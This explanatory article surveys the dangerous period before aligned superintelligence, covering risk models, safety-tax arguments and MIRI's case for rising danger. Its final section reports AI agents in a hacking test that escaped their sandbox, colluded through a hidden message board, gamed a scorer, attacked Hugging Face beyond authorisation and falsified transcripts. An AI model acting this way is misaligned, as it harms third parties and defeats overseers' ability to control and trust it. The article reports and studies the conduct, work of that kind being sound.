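# The dangerous period between strong unaligned AI and aligned superintelligence

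## What the transition period is and where the idea comes from

The transition period is the time from the first artificial intelligence (AI) able to cause a global catastrophe until lasting protection against such AI exists. During this period, nobody has a dependable way to make all such systems safe or to stop the unsafe ones. Writers have called roughly the same period the "time of perils" and the "acute risk period", though the two phrases have different histories and somewhat different meanings. Using either phrase implies that the danger will eventually pass. Not everyone accepts this assumption, and those who do disagree about how to get through the period safely.

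### Alignment, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

Aligned AI is AI that reliably tries to do what its overseers intend, or what is good for people, even when nobody is testing or checking it. The term describes what a system tries to do, not what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival, called confusing the two the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake (Yudkowsky, 2006). His example is the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. People make the same mistake when they argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, or that it will cure diseases because it could.

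The "or" in the definition matters because an AI can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, an AI that faithfully carries out a disastrous instruction is aligned with its overseers but still causes a disaster. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where an AI does not work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, where the builders set out to make the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded.

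Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every task that matters, including research and strategy. Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a brilliant professor who is bad at practical matters, when the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. Persuasion and long-term planning are cognitive skills too, so a superintelligence would be better than people at those as well as at mathematics. It would also be better at building AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this last idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to make themselves smarter would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The usual term now is recursive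 self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples of the second kind, in which people survive. In one, a collapse ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for good. In the other, which Ord calls a world in chains, a totalitarian regime takes global power and never loses it. These outcomes differ from a global catastrophe because they are permanent, whereas a global catastrophe may kill a great many people and still leave a civilization able to recover. Ord notes that societies mostly learn to handle dangerous things by making mistakes and then repairing the damage, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to repair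 it.

### Where the period begins and ends

The period begins at the lower of those two bars, when AI systems can cause a global catastrophe, whether or not they could cause an existential one, and nobody can count on them to behave well. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names the main routes to harm in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. People could misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or developers could lose control of the model itself. Developers may discover that a system can do such things only months later, or may disagree about whether it can, so it is likely to be clear only in hindsight when the period began.

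The end of the period is harder to define than the start, because it depends on what counts as "lasting" protection. One way to judge this is by the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is *h* per year and stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A rate of one in a thousand per year adds up to a chance of catastrophe of about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Protection that lowered the rate to that level would be a great improvement, but it would not end the period. To do that, it must make the rate very low and hold it there, or keep lowering it.

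An aligned superintelligence might end the dangerous period, and so might a ban that governments could enforce. Who would then hold power is a separate, hard question. Someone would have to use the aligned system to stop the next unaligned one, because its existence alone would not.

### State risk and transition risk

The transition period involves two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while a transition risk comes with making a change once, however long the change takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a patient with severe heart disease who faces a choice between the two. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which is a state risk. Surgery carries a much larger transition risk, concentrated in one operation, but if it succeeds, the patient can look forward to years of better health.

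*State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, though it notes some mentions that predate the book. Bostrom uses the term "step risk" where Ord's book *The Precipice* uses "transition risk." An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk, because without any effort to deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry, but transition risks in general are not, because going through a dangerous change twice as fast does not halve the danger and may well increase it.

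The same entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. It also argues that, since most existential risk comes from human activity, most of it must come from moving to new states and little from remaining in the current one. The inference is shaky, because nuclear war is a human-made danger that builds up for as long as rival countries keep their arsenals. AI carries both kinds of risk. If several companies and governments run systems that could do catastrophic harm and that nobody fully trusts, every month brings new chances for someone to misuse one of them, or for a careless developer to catch up with the careful ones. This is state risk. The step risk comes when somebody builds a superintelligence and lets it act in the world. If it is aligned, much of the accumulated danger may go away, but if it is not, there may be no second attempt.

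Suppose, for illustration, that the state risk is 1% a year and the one-off risk of introducing superintelligence is 10%. After a wait of twenty years, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^20 × 0.9, or about 26%. Cutting the wait to ten years lowers it to about 19% if the one-off risk stays the same. But if hurrying doubles the one-off risk to 20%, the total is about 28%, which is worse than waiting twenty years. Whether a longer wait is safer therefore depends on how large the state risk is and how quickly safety work reduces the one-off risk.

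Bostrom grants that superintelligence could arrive through continuous advances and deployments, and uses a single launch as a simplification that should not alter the structure of the problem. But a gradual arrival does blur the line between transition risk and state risk. If developers release a stronger system every few weeks, each release is a small step with its own transition risk, and these risks add up over time much as a state risk does.

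### From the "time of perils" to the "acute risk period"

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was writing about the fate of civilizations on any planet. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined intelligent creatures who discover the laws of nature and, almost at once, make devices that can alter their world. Some of them set limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils"; others perish. Sagan also observed that the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out is the first able to travel to other planets, and that the same technology brought both abilities within a few centuries. This picture is suggestive but offers little evidence, because nobody has observed another civilization.

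Ord's version draws more on history. In *The Precipice*, he dates the dangerous era from the atomic bomb, when the risks humanity posed to itself first exceeded those from nature. He described the era to Fitch as a narrow ledge with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other, "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey". He attributes the danger to humanity's power growing exponentially while its wisdom has not kept up. 80,000 Hours' page presenting the book, also titled *The Precipice*, summarizes the cause the same way. Ord lists unaligned AI as a danger alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and his plan for getting through the period relies heavily on new institutions.

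Bostrom mentions a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner that explains the same era differently, partly in terms of wealth. In this model, societies can already build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period even while raising the danger in the near term. A related phrase, the "hinge of history", comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It refers to how much the present affects the future, which is not quite the same as how dangerous the present is. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* refers readers to William MacAskill's 2022 chapter on whether we live at such a hinge, written for a volume on Parfit's legacy. The entry also reports researcher Carl Shulman's view that the perils will probably last only a few centuries, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI.

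The idea that AI could be the remedy as well as the danger long predates current systems. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wrote that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to "a critical phase in its career", and named machine intelligence among the technologies that offered unprecedented opportunities and risks. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2006 draft, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published as Yudkowsky (2008). He argued that people who underestimate intelligence may build something they cannot control because they think it too weak to hurt them, or may neglect their best hope against the other existential risks. "If AI were a pure liability, matters would be simple", he wrote. In that case, the world would only need to refrain from building it.

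The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, used the phrase "acute risk period" for a narrower argument in a fundraising post at the end of 2017 (MIRI, 2017). MIRI reasoned backward from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so humanity first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgment. That requires ending the acute risk, because people who make irreversible choices under severe time pressure will probably make them catastrophically badly. Ending the risk requires some technology that reduces it, and MIRI thought the most likely source was early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, if its developers used it for a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.

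MIRI wanted that first system to be a "minimal aligned AGI", one with no more capabilities than the job required, since each additional capability would make alignment harder. Some readers took the phrase to mean an AGI with minimal alignment, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* adds that the chain of steps described how the world might succeed, not MIRI's own plan to build anything. The builders would also need strong security, a good understanding of how their system solved problems, and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all of its conditions.

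MIRI placed "solving the full alignment problem" for autonomous AGI in the stable period, after the acute risk had ended. On this view, a weaker system that does a few things safely can help end the danger before anyone has built an aligned superintelligence. MIRI's acute period covered the next few decades, mainly concerned one technology, and ended with a definite task, whereas Sagan and Ord were thinking of centuries of many kinds of danger.

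### The position in late 2026

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, while the methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He also expected a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence, which is a reason for caution about any method tested only on weaker systems.

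Amodei uses the older idea in a November 2026 essay. He writes that AI is passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Amodei, who runs a company that sells the technology, proposes legislation to limit the pace, but he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that AI could be a solution to other existential risks; Amodei expects it to be among the best defenses against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how developers train and test their models, whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, and what governments require of them. He therefore objects to treating the risk as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

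## Why the risk could rise and then fall as AI grows stronger

The risk of disaster may depend on how capable AI is, as well as on how carefully people handle it. Some writers expect the risk to rise as AI passes human ability, peak during the transition period and then fall. Others expect it to keep rising with capability, in which case building stronger AI only increases the danger until someone works out how to align a superintelligence.

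In two essays from October 2024, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made a detailed case for a peak in risk. His case rests on the safety tax, the extra effort it takes to make a technology safe, compared with the effort of making it capable.

### How a safety tax rises and falls

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. A safety tax of 10% means that developers spend a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Some safety problems need little further work once they are solved. For example, builders who use fire-resistant materials can put up much larger buildings without solving the problem of fire again. Others, such as computer security, never go away, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem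 of noisy signals, but using them always reduces efficiency a little.

A technology that can't hurt anyone needs almost no safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because the important safety research is already done. In between, developers must take precautions and also do the research to find them, so the required safety tax will typically peak during this period. Cotton-Barratt allows that a technology might pass through several peaks, or have no peak above its final level if people finish the safety research before they finish making the technology efficient.

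The tax measures how much investment safety requires, and the risk depends on whether people invest that much. A tax of 0.1% should be fairly easy to agree on. If safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capability, developers would need very serious coordination. A sudden rise in the tax is harder to meet than a gradual one, since nearly all new work may have to go into safety just after a jump in capability. Nobody knows how hard the AI safety problem is, so a budget that seems ample could leave a large risk if the problem is harder than assumed.

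### Where the peak would fall for AI

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems, about as good as people at research and strategic planning, would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe on their own because they would find it hard to build an independent base of power. Such a system could hardly set up a secret laboratory to develop its own successors, because that would take so much computing hardware. It might hide inside a leading AI company and steer the work there, but the company has the physical power, and the AI would have to stay far better informed than staff who were watching for this.

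This last safeguard works only if the staff are looking, and a hidden system would have more research to steer now than in 2024. The argument also covers only existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt thinks early systems would more likely cause lesser harm, which could still include a global catastrophe. The transition period could therefore begin while the existential safety tax is still low.

At intermediate levels of capability, AI changes the cost of its own safety. It might help people do research and sign treaties, whereas better solar panels do little for either. If AI automates capabilities research faster than safety research, the required safety tax (spending on safety as a percentage of spending on capabilities) goes up. Suppose developers need one unit of finished safety work for every ten units of finished capabilities work, and a unit of each costs the same at first, so the tax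 is 10%. Then AI makes capabilities work twenty times as productive and safety work only four times as productive. To keep the same ratio of finished work, developers must now spend half as much on safety as on capabilities. The tax has risen to 50%, although the safety problem is no harder.

Automation might be uneven in this period because AI could be superhuman in some fields and much weaker in others. Earlier, while AI is no better than people, human researchers set the speed at which they automate each field, so no field can get far ahead. Later, a strong superintelligence could probably automate any kind of research, and progress would depend largely on where people put their computing power. Cotton-Barratt admits that this reasoning is symmetric, since safety research could be the field that gets ahead. But a fair chance that safety research falls behind is enough to make the period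 dangerous.

AI helps capabilities research more than safety research at first, because capabilities research is easier to score. A developer who changes a training method can check whether the new model solves more problems or learns faster, and can use the result to train an AI to do this research. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it had real power, and no simple score can measure that. Good safety work may also take philosophical judgment about which directions are safer, while capabilities work probably needs less of it. Cotton-Barratt suspects that an AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could judge work without simple scores. Capabilities research would then lose its advantage as superintelligence grew stronger.

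The tax should also fall again because there must be some way to build a mind that by design does mostly safe and useful thinking, even if the first versions need heavy oversight. Moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory of supervising smarter systems by the time strong superintelligence is near. People should also have a clearer shared understanding of which technical paths are dangerous, which would make it easier to agree to accept a high tax if one were still necessary.

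This part of the argument is weaker than the part about automation. Even if a cheap, safe design exists, people may not find it in time. A new kind of AI could also make earlier safety methods obsolete, though Cotton-Barratt expects some general lessons to carry over. If moderately superintelligent systems are to supply the theory, people must be able to trust their work when the danger is greatest. Cotton-Barratt says he is "not super confident" in the picture and offers it to start a discussion.

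### Adding up the danger over time

Even if the danger does peak, the total risk depends on how long the world spends near the top. If *H* is the sum of the hazard rates over all the months of the period, then

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−*H*).

For small rates, this gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the monthly chances of survival.

In an invented example, a mild phase lasts 24 months with a risk of 0.1% a month, and a dangerous phase lasts 12 months with a risk of 1% a month. The mild phase contributes 0.024 to the sum and the dangerous phase contributes 0.12, which gives a total risk of 13.4%. The table shows what happens if developers take twice as long over the dangerous phase.

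| Length of dangerous phase | Hazard per month | Sum over both phases | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1% | 0.144 | 13.4% |
| 24 months | 1% | 0.264 | 23.2% |
| 24 months | 0.5% | 0.144 | 13.4% |
| 24 months | 0.25% | 0.084 | 8.1% |

Slowing down lowers the total risk only if it cuts the monthly hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the phase. If the phase lasts twice as long, the monthly hazard has to fall by more than half.

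*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches the same conclusion, starting from a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is then the sum, over all technology levels, of each level's hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total even if the hazard rises for a while. Stopping permanently at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end. Progress can prevent this only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough. A hazard that shrinks like 1/*t* approaches zero too slowly, because its sum over time still grows without limit.

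Their result requires every kind of progress to speed up together. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls on its own schedule, as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows more slowly than (1 + *t*), the hazards add up to a finite total and humanity has a chance of surviving, but if it grows faster, the total is infinite and that chance is zero. AI safety may well resemble this example, because some of the work takes people time however fast the models improve.

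The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both considerations into one formula, in which the hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability, *h* is the state hazard of having a model that capable in the world, *k* is the step hazard of each advance, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Slower progress adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, so the extra time helps only by letting *S* grow. A month's pause lowers the total risk if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by all the hazard still to come, exceeds the current model's hazard during that month. If safety research achieves nothing, a lasting cut in the computing power for capabilities research raises the total risk.

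Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, which would mean about a 70% risk if sustained for a month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the risk to 15%. With the ordinary amount of safety research, a pause no longer lowers the overall risk from about month 16, because the current model is itself dangerous by then and there is little hazard left to prevent.

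The hazard in this scenario rises until the last day that Gan's main calculation covers. The calculation leaves out later risk because Gan assumes that expert-level AI still under control could help align its successors. The scenario therefore shows how a peak in risk would affect the timing of a pause, but it gives no independent reason to expect a peak.

### Wealth as a reason for risk to fall

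Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why risk could rise and then fall, and it applies to any dangerous technology. Their second model is related to an earlier Aschenbrenner model that Bostrom mentions. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps after giving up the rest for safety. Better technology always raises the hazard if *x* stays the same. But as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible planner lowers *x*.

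They require β to be larger than α, which allows people to become richer and safer at once. If α = 1 and β = 2, for example, and technology grows fourfold, society can keep the hazard constant by halving *x*, and its consumption still doubles. If it sacrifices a little more consumption, the hazard falls. The hazard then follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as wealth grows. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, because some dangerous technologies already exist, so zero growth is not safe.

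The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but does not accept it, according to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. In the version Thorstad examined, consumption drives the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model, where technology raises the hazard directly, withstands this criticism. A larger difficulty for AI is that the model assumes one planner decides for everybody. Competing companies and governments may let the risk keep rising long after a single planner would have started to reduce it.

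If nobody acts to reduce the danger, economic forces alone do not make the risk fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this case in a world run by transformative AI. In one version, the risk at any given time is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly as consumption grows exponentially. In another, the risk levels off at a ceiling. In both versions, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time.

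### The argument from AI's dependence on people

An essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026, *Why Alignment Risk Might Peak Before ASI* (artificial superintelligence), traces the peak to a different cause. It starts from the idea that an agent can plan further ahead when its surroundings are predictable. AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, could search deeply because the board does not change between moves, whereas AlphaStar played a real-time game and had to act before the situation changed. An agent can make its surroundings more predictable to itself by forecasting them better or by controlling them. The essayist conjectures that control starts to take less effort than forecasting as the surroundings grow more complex.

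The analogy is with human history. Early people lived by quick rules of thumb, until farming, settlements and medicine tamed the ecosystem that governed their lives and gave them time for longer thought. Nobody set out to subdue evolution. For an AI in training, people are the equivalent of the ecosystem, because they choose its data, objectives and hardware, and decide whether it keeps running. The AI would therefore face pressure to control people. In the essayist's view, bargaining would not relieve this pressure, because humanity as a whole cannot make a binding commitment. The risk would peak when AI understands people well enough to control them but still depends on them. It would fall later, as AI deals with the wider world directly and people become one unpredictable factor among many.

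Several of these premises are doubtful. Controlling a complex setting is not always easier than predicting it. Farmers irrigate their fields, but they forecast the weather because they cannot control it. An AI would also need only a workable arrangement with the company that runs it, rather than a treaty with all of humanity, and companies routinely honor long contracts. The essayist concedes that the claim about early humans is contested and that the rest of the argument depends on it. In reply to a reader, the essayist also accepts that this mechanism is probably not the main source of misalignment, and that it may require AI that integrates memory and learning in a way present systems do not.

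The theory is also hard to test, because an AI under this pressure would hide its efforts from whoever was measuring them, so finding nothing would prove little. The essayist suggests training similar models to the same capability, some with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples. If the theory is right, the models trained on rewards should more often misbehave by manipulating their human overseers. No such comparison has settled the matter.

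Even if every premise held, only the AI's motive for controlling people would weaken. The essayist thinks existential risk "still grows monotonically", because a rival intelligence would compete with people for the same resources. Humans have destroyed many species without wanting to dominate them. Cotton-Barratt treats AI's dependence on people as a safeguard, since an AI that needs them cannot easily act alone. The two ideas are compatible. Dependence may give AI a reason to control people while denying it the means. If so, the risk would be greatest when AI has gained the means but still has the reason.

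### The case that danger keeps growing

MIRI's *The Problem* is the fullest statement of the opposing view. It starts from the claim that AI will not stay at human level for long. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. It then argues that a system able to finish long, difficult projects must also keep pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles. If the objective is wrong, people who try to correct the system or switch it off become obstacles too, and the more capable the system is, the less they can do to stop it. Many goals that are harmless in a weak system become dangerous in one strong enough to pursue them to extremes.

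MIRI doubts that developers can gradually learn to avoid this danger, because many of the problems will first appear when systems are strong enough for a mistake to be fatal. It compares testing weaker systems to judging whether a person would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Cotton-Barratt expects moderately superintelligent systems to work out how to supervise stronger ones, but MIRI thinks it is unsound to plan on using unaligned AI to help align superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. They want nobody to build superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity.

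MIRI thinks there are ways in principle to build AI without these defects, but that finding them could take several generations of researchers. On this view, a safer period could follow the dangerous one, but people must do the research before they build the dangerous systems instead of relying on those systems to do it.

Both sides expect a more capable system to be more dangerous if safety knowledge stays fixed. They disagree about whether safety knowledge can grow fast enough to offset the added danger. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard before any safety work is about 1,200 times as high for the final model as for the first. Safety research would have to halve the hazard about ten times in 18 months to keep it level, but at full speed it halves it only a little over twice. These figures come from judgments rather than measurements, but they give an idea of how much safety research would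 have to achieve for the risk to fall.

In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's critics mostly accept that the danger is great but dispute how fast AI will advance. One argues that if AI about as good as people at research and computer security exists for several years before anything wildly superhuman, those systems can help with safety and people can study them. This critic thinks a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However long the dragon takes to grow up, what people learned from the harmless baby must hold for the adult the first time it is able to burn the city down.

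The critic grants that conditions will differ once an AI can take over the world but denies that this alone makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. It depends on what the differences are, and the worrying one is that an AI might behave well only until it can win. But an AI could start scheming well before that point, which would let developers practice on schemers too weak to succeed. The defender supposes that two dozen things change between the safe period and the deadly one. If careful developers see early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, six remain, and any one of those may be enough to cause failure.

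Neither side can settle this by analogy. The critic's case requires that dangerous tendencies appear early, that developers recognize them, and that they stop long enough to fix them. Incidents with today's agents are evidence about whether such tendencies appear early. The last condition depends on the companies, and MIRI's defender harshly dismisses the chance that they will stop for long enough.

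Another objection is that the danger would not fall even if alignment were easy. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, since it would make other dangerous technologies easier to create. Alignment does not remove that power, and Nielsen thinks much alignment work hastens its arrival. On this view, Cotton-Barratt's safety tax covers only part of what safety requires, and the effort needed to prevent misuse might keep rising.

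The risk may also have no single peak. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Kasirzadeh (2024) in which AI slowly weakens political and economic structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The risk would then depend on damage already done as well as on the current level of AI, so a world could get through the period of the most dangerous systems and still be too weakened to survive a later shock.

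### Would a superintelligence be wise enough?

Cotton-Barratt's case for a decline also assumes that systems approaching strong superintelligence will have "philosophical competence in some sense." Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on the essay. Aldred gave a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if developers had made it try to do what they wanted. By competent, Aldred meant roughly that it would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. An AI could try to help people and still lead them into a permanent mistake about what is valuable.

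As evidence, Aldred cited OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which had improved much more in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-form writing. Philosophy has few agreed answers to train on. Aldred also mentioned a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 27% chance of solving AI philosophical competence within five years of AGI, but advised readers not to take it too seriously. One model from 2024 is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it fits Cotton-Barratt's own point that AI improves fastest where people can score the results.

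Cotton-Barratt replied by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including the foundations of ethics, and he did not claim that AI would have it. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet check, where a clear framework leads to better predictions. He expects AI to acquire weak competence before strong superintelligence, because it is useful for many tasks and developers can train for it. They can give the AI problems whose answers they know but it does not, and see which training methods produce the best reasoning.

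Cotton-Barratt thinks one question of this kind is whether a new AI would do something that well-informed people would ultimately regard as terrible. Weak competence would therefore help with research on aligning the next system. If developers have kept their systems more or less aligned until then, he thinks a later alignment failure accounts for a fairly small part of the total risk.

The reply answers part of the objection by explaining how AI could become good at alignment research without settling the foundations of ethics. But skill on problems with known answers must still carry over to problems that nobody can check, which is close to the leap that worries MIRI. Cotton-Barratt also limits the claim to systems that try to do what people intend, and does not extend it to building an AI that would be safe to make sovereign. A low safety tax at that stage would not protect people who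 gave such a system lasting authority and later found it had been wrong about what was good for them.

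## What strong but unaligned agents have done and could do

The hope that developers will learn from weaker systems depends on dangerous behavior appearing early, before it can do lasting harm. Some did appear in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to.

In a technical report on the attack, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. The other main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days there, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents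 had sent each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could see the models' full ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

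Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given such a task kept looking for other ways to solve it. They could install software from a shared server, and on July 8 one agent worked out how to leave messages there for others. It first asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. When another agent found the messages, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. METR's account of the agents' beliefs and motives comes mainly from these notes.

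Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 more or less cryptic notes to one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part. They soon discovered how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI was not running it and they would have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

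One agent with a large remaining computing budget did much of the organizing. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Agents with little budget left volunteered, some after persuasion, for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Later, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

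Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning it made Hugging Face's servers return private files, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least a few hours. In under 13 hours the agents went from a foothold in one process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

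At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The damage was modest. The agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's account, reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had changed any public model or software package. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, confirmed to Axios that the agents had also broken into a Modal customer's workspace (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026),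 the company replaced credentials, tightened controls and reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI had passed up several chances to stop this. Agents in training started leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI moved to a clean copy of the server, which erased the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

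### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's simpler account is that they were trying to find the solutions. If METR is right, the attack was several steps removed from the agents' final goal, since they wanted to understand the scorer so that they could deceive it and pass a test. MIRI argues that a system able to finish hard projects will treat safeguards as obstacles, which predicts this kind of behavior, although MIRI has far more capable systems in mind.

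The agents' notes show that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the findings on LessWrong, quotes an agent that judged the plan malicious and decided not to join.

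OpenAI traces the behavior to training. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model that cheats without getting caught learns to cheat again, which is called reward hacking. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that this sort of probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also taught its models to work in teams through an official tool, and some learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing.

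The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed there were among the 22% that no model had solved. So the persistence that makes an agent useful on a long project also led these agents to go beyond what they were allowed to do.

Some agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least a fifth of those METR examined showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% left false entries in their transcripts. METR found only small tests of falsification, but could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave METR.

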